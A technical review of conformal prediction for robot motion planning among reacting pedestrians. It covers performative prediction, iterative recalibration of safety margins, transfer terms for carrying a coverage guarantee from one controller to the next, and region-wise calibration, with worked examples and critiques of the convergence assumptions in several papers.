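An error quantile measured on new runs of the deployed controller is correct for that controller, but not for the one that uses it as its new margin. The obvious response is to repeat the procedure and hope that the margin changes less each time. Machine learning researchers had already studied this kind of repeated updating for other predictions, mainly credit scores, and had worked out when it converges.

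### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining means collecting data from D(θ), fitting the best model to them, deploying that model and repeating the process. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

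One of their examples is a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The forecast influences the coin. With illustrative numbers, the true probability of heads is ½ + 0.2X + 0.1θX, so the best fit to data collected under θ is 0.2 + 0.1θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.22 and 0.222, approaching the stable value 0.2/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.2222. The pedestrian example with a loop gain of 0.5 has the same structure, since recalibration turns a margin r into 0.9 + 0.5r.

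The stable model is not the most accurate one. In the coin example, θ = 0.25 has the lowest average error because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs cases in which stable models are arbitrarily worse than the best one. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that there can be several stable models.

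The safety claim depends on the margin being stable. A fixed point r* equals the error quantile of the controller that uses it, so its coverage is on target, but it may be wider than necessary. Suppose pedestrians wait for a car that keeps a small margin, giving a 90% error quantile of 0.8 metres. If the car keeps more than 1.5 metres, they start to cross and hesitate, and the quantile is 2 metres. Both 0.8 and 2 metres are fixed points with 90% coverage. A designer who starts with no margin ends up at 0.8 metres, and one who starts at 2.5 metres ends up at 2.

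Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. They measure this reaction in 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Let ε be the largest such distance per unit change in θ, let b bound how fast the gradient of the training loss can change, and let c > 0 be a lower bound on the loss's curvature. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εb/c. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

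Without such conditions, retraining can go on forever. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The model then alternates between forecasting 1 and 0, and no stable forecast exists.

### Starting from a safe threshold

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted these ideas to a decision threshold that has to keep an error rate below α. They start from a threshold so cautious that no errors occur, and loosen it in rounds. In each round, they collect data under the current threshold and estimate the error rate that each looser threshold would have had on those data. They add an allowance for sampling error to each estimate, and another for people's reaction, which equals τ times the proposed change in the threshold. They then adopt the loosest threshold whose total is at most α, and stop once the changes become small.

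If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, then with probability at least 1 − δ every threshold along the way keeps the error rate at or below α. The final threshold's error rate is also within a chosen distance of α, so that threshold is not needlessly cautious.

In the pedestrian example with plenty of data, the designer could start with a margin of 2 metres, which the error never exceeds. With τ = 0.5 per metre, the next two margins are 1.93 and 1.89 metres, and later ones fall toward 1.8. Coverage drops from 100% to 96.7%, then to 94.4%, and stays above 90% in every round.

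Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data, with simulated applicants who lower their apparent risk when this gets them approved. They used 2,000 samples per round and allowed an error rate of up to 30%. The final threshold kept the error rate within this limit when τ was at least as large as the sensitivity, which they estimated at no more than 1.38, and also for some smaller values of τ. A larger τ required more rounds.

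A robot designer would need a bound on how strongly people react, and a starting margin that is never too small but still leaves the planner a path. A bank can get both more easily. It can start by sending every application to a human reviewer, but a car that keeps an enormous distance from everyone may not be able to move.

### Deploying, recalibrating and repeating

Binny and Dixit start with a margin of zero and approach the fixed point from the other side. Each round of their procedure has four steps.

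1. Deploy the planner with the current margins, one for each look-ahead time.
2. Record K new runs and take the largest prediction error in each run, separately for each look-ahead time.
3. Compute the calibrated quantile q of these scores.
4. Replace the margin r by (1 − λ)r + λq, where the weight λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the new margin is simply q, and smaller values smooth the change.

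They stop when the change falls below a chosen tolerance. In the pedestrian example, without smoothing and with enough data to ignore sampling error, the rounds go as follows.

| Margin in use | Coverage with that margin | Quantile of the new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 45% | 1.35 m |
| 1.35 m | 67.5% | 1.575 m |
| 1.575 m | 79% | 1.69 m |
| 1.69 m | 84% | 1.74 m |

The margin's distance from its fixed point of 1.8 metres halves in each round. After n updates, coverage is (1 − α)(1 − κⁿ), so it comes within one percentage point of the target after seven updates for κ = 0.5 and after 43 for κ = 0.9. Coverage is below 90% in every round because the margin approaches 1.8 metres from below.

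The stopping rule affects the final coverage. In this example, coverage drops by one percentage point for each centimetre between the margin and the new quantile. Binny and Dixit's pseudocode stops when the new quantile is within a set tolerance of the margin in use. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres, which they use in one experiment, the procedure would end at 1.74 metres with 87% coverage. In their text, they instead compare successive smoothed margins, and smoothing makes those differences small even when the margin is far from settled. Under that rule, with the same tolerance and λ = 0.2, the procedure would end at 0.94 metres with 47% coverage.

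If κ is 1, the margin grows by 0.9 metres in every round. If κ is 1.2, the first margins are 0.9, 1.98 and 3.28 metres, and the steps keep growing. Smoothing slows this growth but does not stop it. For κ between 0 and 1, smoothing also slows convergence. With κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, each round leaves 60% of the remaining distance to the final margin instead of 50%.

Smoothing does help when a wider margin makes people much easier to predict, because recalibration then overshoots. Suppose that over some range the quantile is 3 − 1.5r metres. The fixed point is 1.2 metres, but a margin of 1.25 leads to 1.13, then 1.31, then 1.03, each further from the fixed point than the last. With λ = 0.5, the margin goes from 1.25 to 1.19, then settles at 1.20. If each extra metre of margin lowers the quantile by k metres, the procedure converges for any λ below 2/(1 + k). Smoothing also averages out sampling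 noise, which otherwise keeps the margin moving slightly even at the fixed point.

### When a quantile jumps

The convergence theorem of Binny and Dixit assumes that the planner and the calibration step are both Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in each one's output is at most a constant times the change in its input. When the margin changes, the distribution of trajectories moves by at most L_MPC times that change in 1-Wasserstein distance. When the distribution moves, its quantile changes by at most L_CP times the distance moved. If L_MPC × L_CP is below 1, a full round is a contraction, which brings any two distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated rounds then converge to a single fixed point from any start.

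The assumption about calibration is false without further conditions. The following counterexample is not from the paper. Suppose the error is 0.5 metres in 90.5% of runs and 5 metres in the other 9.5%, so the 90% quantile is 0.5 metres. If one run in a hundred then changes from 0.5 to 5 metres, the average movement is 0.01 × 4.5 = 0.045 metres, but the quantile rises by 4.5 metres, a hundred times as much. If 9.95% of runs had started with the large error, changing one run in a thousand would have been enough and the ratio would have been a thousand, so no finite L_CP covers all such cases.

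Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, citing the worst-case quantile of Aolaritei and colleagues, Q(1 − α + ρ) + ε. The formula supports their claim if every score moves by at most ε, because ρ is then zero. But the 1-Wasserstein distance can also be small when a few scores move a long way, and then Q(1 − α + ρ) can be far above Q(1 − α).

The jump needs a gap in the distribution near the quantile, so requiring the probability density there to be at least some m > 0 rules it out. This still does not give a Lipschitz bound in 1-Wasserstein distance. For example, if errors are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 metre and half of those between 0.89 and 0.91 metres are raised by 2 centimetres, the quantile rises by 1 centimetre while the average movement is 0.02 centimetres, a ratio of 50. If the interval and the shift are both ten times smaller, the ratio is 500. When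 both distributions have density at least m between their two quantiles, a distance W between them bounds the quantile's change by √(W/m), and the slope of this bound grows without limit as W approaches zero.

The density condition does work with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which Binny and Dixit mention in a footnote as an alternative. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities of staying below any given value. If it is d, the quantile moves by at most d/m. In the pedestrian example, m is 1 per metre and each metre of margin changes these probabilities by at most 0.5, so the quantile moves by at most 0.5 metres per metre of margin and the procedure converges, as the table shows. A designer can also use the loop gain κ directly instead of a distance between distributions, since the quantile cannot change faster than the scores of individual runs.

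The gap in the counterexample is realistic, because a pedestrian either steps into the road or stays on the pavement. Suppose that 12% of pedestrians step out when the car's margin is small and 8% when it is large, and that the prediction error is 3 metres when they step out and at most 0.5 metres otherwise. A margin of 0.5 metres then leads to a quantile of 3, and a margin of 3 leads back to 0.5, so the procedure alternates between them, like the forecasts of 1 and 0, and may have no fixed point. Yet a margin of 3 metres covers every run. The safety claim requires only that the margin be at least as large as the quantile it produces, so a designer who insists that the two be equal could reject a good controller.

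The planner's behaviour can also change abruptly. Binny and Dixit justify their assumption about the planner with results for strongly convex problems whose constraints vary smoothly. Collision avoidance is not convex, because the car may pass on the left or the right, and a centimetre of extra margin can change which side it chooses. The distribution over many runs may still change gradually, because only a few runs are close to switching sides at any one margin, but the designer would have to measure how gradually.

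### Two and three simulated vehicles

Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that start on a circle and head for roughly opposite points, so their paths cross near the middle. A recurrent neural network forecasts the other vehicles' positions up to one second ahead in ten steps. Only the ego agent used a margin in the two-vehicle simulations, while all three agents used one in the three-vehicle simulations. One-time calibration used 1,000 runs. The iterative procedure split the same number into four rounds of 250, and a second version also retrained the predictor in each round. Each method then had 200 test runs.

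| Vehicles (misses allowed) | Method | Misses | Collisions | Goal reached safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (15%) | No margin | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two (15%) | One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two (15%) | Iterative | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two (15%) | Iterative, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three (10%) | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three (10%) | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
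| Three (10%) | Iterative | 11.03% | 1% | 87.5% |
| Three (10%) | Iterative, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, one-time calibration made the ego agent too cautious. It strayed about twice as far from its reference path as with the iterative versions, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the same method produced margins that failed four times as often as allowed. The experiments differ in which vehicles use a margin as well as in the number of vehicles, so they do not show which difference reversed the effect.

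The iterative procedure brought the miss rate much closer to the target in both cases. With three vehicles the rate was 11.03%, still above the permitted 10%, but a difference of one point is well within the sampling error of 250 calibration runs and 200 tests. The procedure made the three vehicles more successful only when the predictor was also retrained. Without retraining, they took longer and strayed further from their paths than after a single calibration, so much of the practical benefit came from better predictions.

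Binny and Dixit define a miss rate over prediction instances, not runs. Their figures for single look-ahead times are all multiples of 1/200 with two vehicles and 1/600 with three, which suggests that they counted each run once per vehicle and look-ahead time and then averaged. The share of runs with at least one miss must be at least as high and could be considerably higher. But Lindemann and colleagues showed that one-step forecasts matter most for the safety proof. Binny and Dixit's miss rate for these forecasts with three vehicles was 1.8% with retraining and 12.5% without.

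The results also show that a single small change in a margin is weak evidence that it has settled. With three vehicles and no retraining, the procedure met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins began to change again when the authors let it continue. They conclude that the fixed point was unstable. The margins oscillated more with less smoothing, which is consistent with a response that overshoots. If the theorem's conditions had held, the margins would have converged to its fixed point from any starting values, apart from sampling noise.

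### Simulating the reaction, or modelling it

Collecting hundreds of runs per round takes time. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) runs the whole loop in simulation while the robot is moving. The robot first plans a path with no margin. A crowd simulator then generates people who react to that path, the method computes error quantiles from their movements, and the robot plans again using those quantiles as margins. The method repeats this up to ten times before the robot's next move. A penalty for departing from the previous plan has an effect similar to smoothing.

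Their safety theorem assumes that the loop has converged, meaning that the last two plans cause the same human behavior. It adds up failure probabilities over people and time steps, giving a bound of 1 − αNT for N people and T steps. With α = 0.05, ten people and five steps, the bound is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A bound of 90% would require α = 0.002 and thus at least 499 recorded errors for each look-ahead time.

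In 100 simulated test cases with ten people, the predicted regions contained a person's next five positions 93% of the time, compared with 85% for margins calibrated once on crowds without a robot. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of cases, compared with 99% with the earlier margins, so the better coverage made no visible difference to safety. One pass through the loop gave the same coverage as three or ten, which the authors attribute to using the same model of human behavior, ORCA, for both calibration and testing. The gain therefore came from including the robot in the calibration runs, and the test is weak evidence of what repeated recalibration adds. Real people do not follow ORCA, and an error in the simulator would carry over to every margin computed from it.

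A planner can also estimate the reaction without collecting new runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft, increases past prediction errors by a factor that depends on how close the other vehicle is. With the thesis's settings, the increase is at most 25%. The planner measures the KL divergence between the original and enlarged errors, and uses a ball of that radius to widen its regions whenever another vehicle departs from its forecast. In a driving simulator with an 80% target, coverage was 77%, compared with 70% for regions that ignored the shift. The share of time steps in which the car was off the road or in a collision fell from 22% to 16%.

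Prediction regions built for a constant worst-case shift achieved 93% coverage, but the car then failed in 24% of time steps, often because it had no room left and drove off the road. Prashar chose the reaction formula by judgment, so the coverage guarantee depends on how accurate that formula is. Much of the shift also came from outside the loop, because he himself changed the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20%.

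### Freezing the controller and testing it

A designer who has found a promising margin, by whatever method, can justify it without a convergence theorem by freezing the entire controller, including the margin and the predictor, and testing it on fresh runs. Because the controller does not change between the test and deployment, the test runs and later runs come from the same distribution, provided that the surroundings stay the same.

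If the true coverage were below 90%, the probability that the error stays within the margin in all of 29 independent test runs would be less than 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Twenty-nine runs without a miss therefore support at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The same standard allows one miss in 46 runs, two in 61, and 12 (6%) in 200, the number of runs in Binny and Dixit's experiments. For a single vehicle and look-ahead time, a miss rate of 7.1% would thus be below the permitted 10% but too high to establish 90% coverage at this confidence level.

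The test requires 29 clean runs, so a margin with exactly 90% coverage will almost always fail, and one with 95% coverage will pass only 23% of the time. It therefore makes sense to test a margin somewhat larger than the estimated fixed point, or to plan for more runs. Repeated attempts also need a stricter standard, because a poor controller may eventually pass by luck. A designer who allows for five attempts and wants 95% confidence overall can require 44 clean runs in each attempt.

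*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a general theory in which calibration also comes last. The method retrains the predictor until it is nearly stable, then uses fresh data to determine the error bound. L is the largest change in the data distribution, in total variation, per unit of distance between two predictors. If the final predictor is within ε of the stable one, its error bound holds at the stable distribution with probability at least 1 − α − Lε. For L below 1, the data needed for a given accuracy grow as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much. For L of 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage at the stable point in every environment unless it sometimes returns a set containing all possible outcomes. L depends on how the distance between predictors is measured, so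 it is not interchangeable with κ.

In their setting, only the predictor affects the data, so the designer can change the error bound afterwards without changing the data. A robot's margin, however, is part of its controller. If fresh runs give a quantile of 1.6 metres for a controller with a margin of 1.9 metres, the designer can keep the larger margin, and the safety claim holds if the quantile includes an allowance for sampling error. Reducing the margin to 1.6 metres would create an untested controller. The number of runs needed for the test, unlike the number needed to find the stable point, does not depend on how strongly people react, although strong reactions make it harder to find a margin that passes.

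The test does not protect anyone during the earlier rounds, because in each one the vehicle drives with a margin calibrated for the previous controller. With three vehicles, the first calibrated margins of Binny and Dixit missed 40.9% of the time without retraining and 71.25% with it, and with retraining 5.8% of the vehicles' runs ended in a collision. Engineers can run these rounds in a simulator or on a closed track, but the final test then has to take place among people who react as they will after deployment. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, also distinguish convergence to a fixed point from coverage after each update. Coverage during the iteration requires a margin that already allows for the next controller's errors, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues obtain by adding an offset to the old quantile.

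## Late 2025: carrying a guarantee from one controller to the next

The offset comes from research on attacks against image classifiers. An attacker can make a neural network misread a photograph by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, found that such attacks also break conformal guarantees. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, prediction sets calibrated for 90% coverage contained the correct label for only about 30% of attacked images. Their fix requires only a limit on how much an attack can raise the error score. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues posted their planning paper in November 2025 and published it at the L4DC conference in June 2026. They apply the fix to robots by treating a change in the robot's own plan as the attack.

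### Raising the bound by the largest possible change

Suppose an attack can raise the score of any image by at most M. The user calibrates on clean images to get the quantile q, then uses q + M as the bound. The clean score of a new image is at most q with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it is, the attacked score is at most q + M. Coverage under attack is therefore at least 1 − α, regardless of how the attack works or what the attacker knows.

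Similar reasoning gives a floor on coverage when the bound stays at q. If the clean score is at most q − M, the attacked score is at most q, so coverage is at least the share of clean scores that are at most q − M. In the pedestrian example, this floor is 45%, which equals the coverage after the first deployment.

For a neural network, M is hard to find because a tiny change in the pixels can change the output a great deal. Gendler and colleagues therefore smooth the score by averaging it over many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and applying a fixed transformation. An attack of size a can raise this smoothed score by at most a/σ. But the average has to be estimated from a finite number of copies, and the original guarantee did not account for the estimation error. It was therefore valid only asymptotically, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single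 Binary Certificate* (2025) points out. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) added an allowance for the error. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected sets often contained every possible label, so the correction was useful only with further changes to the scores.

A robot's planner needs no smoothing because its error score is the largest distance between the forecast and the pedestrian's true position, and moving the pedestrian by 10 centimetres changes that distance by at most 10 centimetres. The hard part is finding out how far a new plan can move the pedestrian.

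### From attacked images to changed plans

In the planning paper, a policy π is a list of control inputs u₀, …, u_{T−1} that the car fixes before the run. The car moves according to x_{t+1} = f_X(x_t, u_t), and the pedestrian according to

y_{t+1} = f_Y(y_t, x_t, u_t, ν_t),

where the random noise ν_t stands for everything unpredictable about the pedestrian. The designer does not have to know f_Y, only limits on how strongly it responds to its inputs. These limits are Lipschitz constants. For example, L_Yx is the most that the pedestrian's next position can change per unit change in the car's current position.

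Suppose we run the old plan and the new plan with the same random draws ν_t. Let D be the largest difference between the two plans at any time step.

1. *The car.* Both runs start from the same positions. At each step, the gap between the two cars is at most L_Xx times the previous gap plus L_Xu × D. Over T steps, it never exceeds A_T × D, where A_T = L_Xu(1 + L_Xx + … + L_Xx^{T−1}).
2. *The pedestrian.* At each step, the gap between the two pedestrians is at most L_Yy times the previous gap plus (L_Yx A_T + L_Yu) × D. Over T steps, it never exceeds β_T × D, where β_T = (L_Yx A_T + L_Yu)(1 + L_Yy + … + L_Yy^{T−1}).
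3. *The error score.* The forecast is the same in both runs, so their scores differ by at most β_T × D.

This gives the transfer term, M = β_T‖π_new − π_old‖, where the double bars denote the largest difference D.

Only one of the two runs takes place, and the pairing is a way to compare two distributions. In every pair, the new score is at most the old score plus M, so whenever the old score is at most q, the new one is at most q + M. This means q + M covers at least as many runs under the new plan as q does under the old, and the quantile cannot rise by more than M. Swapping the two plans shows that it cannot fall by more than M either.

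A limit on every run is much stronger than a limit on the average, and it rules out the jumps that undermined Binny and Dixit's convergence theorem. In the earlier counterexample, the average moved by only 4.5 centimetres, but M would be at least 4.5 metres because it has to cover the largest change in any run. In robust conformal prediction, M would be called the radius of a displacement ball, but here the designer calculates it from the change in the plan.

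The new plan and M both depend on the calibration runs. This does not invalidate the guarantee, because both are fixed once the calibration set is fixed, just as a radius that grows with the margin is. A calibration-conditional guarantee for q under the old plan therefore becomes one for q + M under the new plan, as Cherenson and Panagou prove in extending the method to teams of robots.

### Finding the new margin

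The new margin has to be at least q + M. But M depends on the new plan, and the planner needs the margin to produce that plan. If π*(r) is the plan that the planner produces with margin r, the condition is

r_new ≥ q + β_T‖π*(r_new) − π_old‖.

One way to satisfy the inequality is by trial and error. The algorithm picks a margin between q and the largest permitted value, runs the planner, and checks whether the inequality holds. If it does, the algorithm tries a smaller margin; if not, it tries a larger one. This implicit method gives the least conservative margin, but every trial requires solving the whole planning problem.

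The explicit method replaces the trials with a formula. It assumes that the plan changes by at most L_U per unit change in the margin. The loop gain is then κ = β_T L_U, and it is enough to satisfy

r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

If q ≤ r_old, the margin can shrink. The absolute value is then r_old − r_new, and collecting terms gives (1 + κ)r_new ≥ q + κr_old. If q > r_old, the margin has to expand, and the same steps give (1 − κ)r_new ≥ q − κr_old. For κ below 1, the smallest solutions are

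- r_new = (q + κr_old)/(1 + κ) when shrinking;
- r_new = (q − κr_old)/(1 − κ) when expanding.

The safety theorem covers both methods. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, the new controller's error score is at most r_new in at least a fraction 1 − α of its runs. If the planner also finds a plan that is safe for every error up to r_new, the run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee therefore holds before the new controller has made any runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues later used the same method for model error in safety filters.

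### The rule in the pedestrian example

The score is again S = Z + 0.5r, and its 90% quantile is 0.9 + 0.5r metres. The designer starts with a margin of 3 metres, knows that κ = 0.5 and has enough data to ignore sampling error.

| Margin in use | Quantile of its runs | Transfer term | Next margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.4 m | 0.20 m | 2.6 m |
| 2.6 m | 2.2 m | 0.13 m | 2.33 m |
| 2.33 m | 2.07 m | 0.09 m | 2.16 m |
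| 2.16 m | 1.98 m | 0.06 m | 2.04 m |

Each round moves the margin a third of the remaining way to its fixed point of 1.8 metres. Coverage is 100% as long as the margin is at least 2 metres, then falls toward 90% without dropping below it. Starting from 2 metres, the rule gives margins of 1.93 and 1.89 metres in the first two rounds, the same values as the performative risk control of Li and colleagues.

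In this example, setting the margin to the new quantile would also have been safe, because a smaller margin made the errors smaller, but the designer may not know that in advance. Suppose instead that a closer car makes the pedestrian harder to predict, with S = Z + 1.8 − 0.5r for margins up to 3 metres. At a margin of 3 metres, the quantile is 1.2 metres. If that becomes the next margin, every score lies between 1.2 and 2.2 metres, and coverage is zero. The shrinking formula gives a margin of (1.2 + 1.5)/1.5 = 1.8 metres, and coverage is exactly 90%. Because the transfer term has to allow for both directions of response, the margin falls more slowly than necessary in the first case.

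Expansion reaches the fixed point faster than Binny and Dixit's procedure, which only approaches it over many rounds. With the original response and no initial margin, the quantile is 0.9 metres, so the next margin is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 metres, which is the fixed point. However, if κ is close to 1, expansion can also require a larger margin than a street has room for.

Overestimating κ is safe but slows convergence, because the shrinking formula satisfies its inequality for any κ, even above 1. In the first example, a designer who assumes κ = 2 still approaches 1.8 metres from above, but removes a sixth of the remaining distance per round instead of the third removed with the correct value. Underestimating κ is dangerous. In the second example, κ = 0.2 would give a margin of 1.5 metres and coverage of 45%.

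### Convergence

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also prove that the margin approaches a fixed point r* if κ is below 1/3. Their bound on the distance |r − r*| after one round is

2κ/(1 − κ) times the previous distance, plus |η|/(1 − κ),

where η is the difference between the calibrated quantile and the true one. The first factor is below 1 exactly when κ < 1/3. If η never exceeds C, the margin ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of the fixed point. Suppose that the density of scores near the quantile is at least 1 per metre. With 1,000 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula limits η to about 8 centimetres in any one round with 95% probability. If that limit held in every round, a controller with κ = 0.2 would settle within 20 centimetres of r*. The density condition matters only for convergence, and the safety theorem does not need it.

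The example above converged with κ = 0.5, so the limit of 1/3 is sufficient but not necessary. The proof applies the worst-case expansion factor, 2κ/(1 − κ), to every round, but for κ below 1 the margin can expand at most once without sampling error. An expansion always produces a margin at least as large as its own quantile, and such a margin lies at or above the fixed point r*. Every later round then shrinks the margin and multiplies its distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1. Sampling error can push the margin below r* and cause another expansion, but the same calculation keeps its distance from r* within a fixed multiple of the largest sampling error. In practice, the difficulty is obtaining a trustworthy κ below 1.

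### The number of runs per round

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues obtain a calibration-conditional guarantee by raising the quantile level with the simple formula from the survey by Lindemann and colleagues. The level must stay below 100%, which requires at least 150 runs per round when α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The bound is the largest recorded score with exactly 150 runs and the 939th smallest with 1,000.

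Cherenson and Panagou calculate the rank directly from the binomial distribution. Their method gives a finite bound from n runs if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Here, 29 runs are enough, and with 1,000 runs the method selects about the 916th score. If scores are spread evenly over a metre, this reduces the margin by about 2 centimetres. Needing fewer runs matters more, because every round requires a new batch.

Each round's bound can also fail with probability δ. With δ = 0.05 and fresh runs in every round, the guaranteed probability that the first ten bounds all hold is only about 60%. To raise it to 95%, the designer can set δ = 0.005, which increases the minimum under the simple formula to 265 runs per round. For an unlimited number of rounds, the designer can start at δ = 0.025 and halve it each time, so that the failure probabilities add up to at most 5%. The minimum then rises by about 35 runs with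 each new round. If the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance and only the last controller will carry passengers, the last round's confidence level is enough. A designer who stops when the results look good has to account for the failure probabilities of all the rounds.

### A pedestrian and a quadcopter

In the first case study, a simulated car drives to a goal past a pedestrian, who moves away from the car faster as it gets closer. The predictor assumes that the pedestrian ignores the car and keeps walking at constant velocity. Calibrating once and keeping that margin gave coverage near zero, against a target of 90%. The iterative method kept coverage on target in every round, and its margin settled near 0.78 after a few rounds.

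Coverage near zero is much lower than the 45% in the pedestrian example, and the settings in an earlier version of the paper suggest why. The random part of the pedestrian's movement had a standard deviation of 0.016 per step in each direction, while the car's influence could move the pedestrian by up to 0.1 per step. When runs under the same plan differ so little, the calibrated bound lies just above nearly all of their scores, so a moderate shift puts almost every score above it. Real pedestrians vary more, so a single calibration would probably fail less completely on a real street.

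The earlier version also states that κ was sometimes above 1, which the explicit formula does not allow. The authors therefore estimated κ near the current plan, by slightly changing the margin and the plan and measuring the effect, and treated it as a tunable parameter. Such a local slope does not bound the effect of larger changes. The result is evidence that the rule works well in this simulation, but it does not test whether a designer can obtain the constants the theorem requires.

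The second study used a quadcopter, whose dynamics have many more dimensions. Every update rule in the comparison kept all runs safe, so the study does not show that the transfer term improved safety. The study used κ = 0.6. If that value is a true upper bound, the safety theorem applies, but the convergence theorem does not, because 0.6 is above 1/3.

### What the designer has to supply

The theorem covers every controller except the first, so the algorithm starts from a policy that the designer already knows is safe, perhaps because its margin is very large or because the first runs are on a closed track. A large first margin also helps because later rounds mostly shrink it. Any plan that is safe with a larger margin is also safe with a smaller one, so shrinking the margin never leaves the planner without a solution or makes its best plan worse. But the first margin must still be small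 enough to leave the car a path.

The constant β_T is harder to supply because it grows exponentially with the length of the run if L_Yy is above 1. In an invented example with steps of 0.1 seconds, the car's position changes by 0.1 metres per step for each extra metre per second of speed. The pedestrian's next position changes by at most 0.05 metres for each metre the car is displaced, and by at most 1.05 metres for each metre the pedestrian is displaced. A change of 1 metre per second in the planned speed then gives a transfer term of 0.63 metres for a one-second run, 52 metres for five seconds and about 1,300 metres for ten. No pedestrian reacts like that, but the formula assumes the largest possible reaction at every step, always in the direction that increases the gap.

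The latest version of the paper proposes estimating the constants from data instead. The designer runs the planner and the environment at several margins and takes the steepest slope between any two of them. Under assumptions about how densely the tested margins cover the range, this slope is an upper bound with confidence 1 − δ_β, and the overall confidence falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β. The estimate requires repeating a run with the same random numbers and a different margin. This is possible in a simulator but not with real pedestrians, so the estimate describes simulated pedestrians and the constant cannot be checked directly on the street, although new runs can reveal that coverage is too low.

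Some reactions have no useful Lipschitz constant. A pedestrian, for example, may either wait or step into the road, so M has to cover a difference of several metres even if only a few of the paired runs differ that much. A possible remedy, based on the two radii of Aolaritei and colleagues, is to let M cover most pairs and set aside a share ρ for the rest, but the designer then has to justify ρ as well as M.

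L_U is not finite where the planner switches from one side of a pedestrian to the other. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it under conditions, including a convex planning problem with a unique solution, that exclude most obstacle avoidance. The implicit method is more robust here because it measures the actual difference between the two plans. If no margin in the permitted range satisfies the method's inequality, the designer can keep the old controller, whose guarantee from the previous round still holds.

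Finally, the car must follow its list of inputs regardless of what the pedestrian does, whereas most planners replan at every step. With replanning, the car's inputs depend on the pedestrian's movements, so the designer can no longer calculate a fixed difference between two controllers before the run. The car and the pedestrian can also amplify each other's reactions, which the formula for β_T leaves out.

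### One calibration for many plans

*Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), from Xiang Yin's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presents a method that avoids repeated rounds. It calibrates once on recorded runs that contain many different plans, then looks up an error bound for the car's candidate plan. The predictor takes the planned inputs and current positions, so it can forecast how a pedestrian will react to that plan.

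The method assumes, as the reweighting methods do, that the error distribution for a given situation and plan is the same under every policy, so a new policy only changes how often each combination occurs. It divides the situations and plans into regions and calibrates each region separately, instead of calculating likelihood ratios. Within a region, the error distributions at two points may differ in total variation by at most L_R times the distance between the points. If the region has diameter Δ, a new mix of cases inside it can lower coverage by at most L_R Δ. The bound for that region is therefore the quantile at level 1 − α + L_R Δ. With α = 0.15 and L_R Δ = 0.05, this is the 90% quantile. Regions must be small enough to keep L_R Δ below α.

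This leaves a small circular dependency inside the planner, since the bound depends on the region, the region on the plan, and the plan on the bound. An inner loop optimises the plan with the bounds held fixed. An outer loop looks up the bounds for the resulting plan and checks whether the plan is still safe with them. If it isn't, the planner returns the previous plan, which has already passed the check. The car therefore always follows a plan that satisfies the constraint with the bounds of its own region, provided the planner starts from a conservative plan that also does.

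Wang and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crosswalk, with pedestrians who react to it according to a model that earlier researchers had checked against real trajectories. They compared their method with the adaptive planner of Dixit and colleagues over 200 runs per setting. Both methods permitted a failure rate of 15%.

| Pedestrians | Adaptive: success | Adaptive: speed | Region-wise: success | Region-wise: speed |
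|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 9.6 m/s | 99.5% | 12.5 m/s |
| 5 | 92.5% | 7.0 m/s | 99.5% | 8.4 m/s |
| 9 | 93.5% | 6.4 m/s | 100% | 7.4 m/s |

Both methods succeeded in every run with a second vehicle model that included wind resistance, and the region-wise method was again faster. Planning with the first model took 105 to 117 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the 100-millisecond control period. The authors consider this fast enough for a high-level planner.

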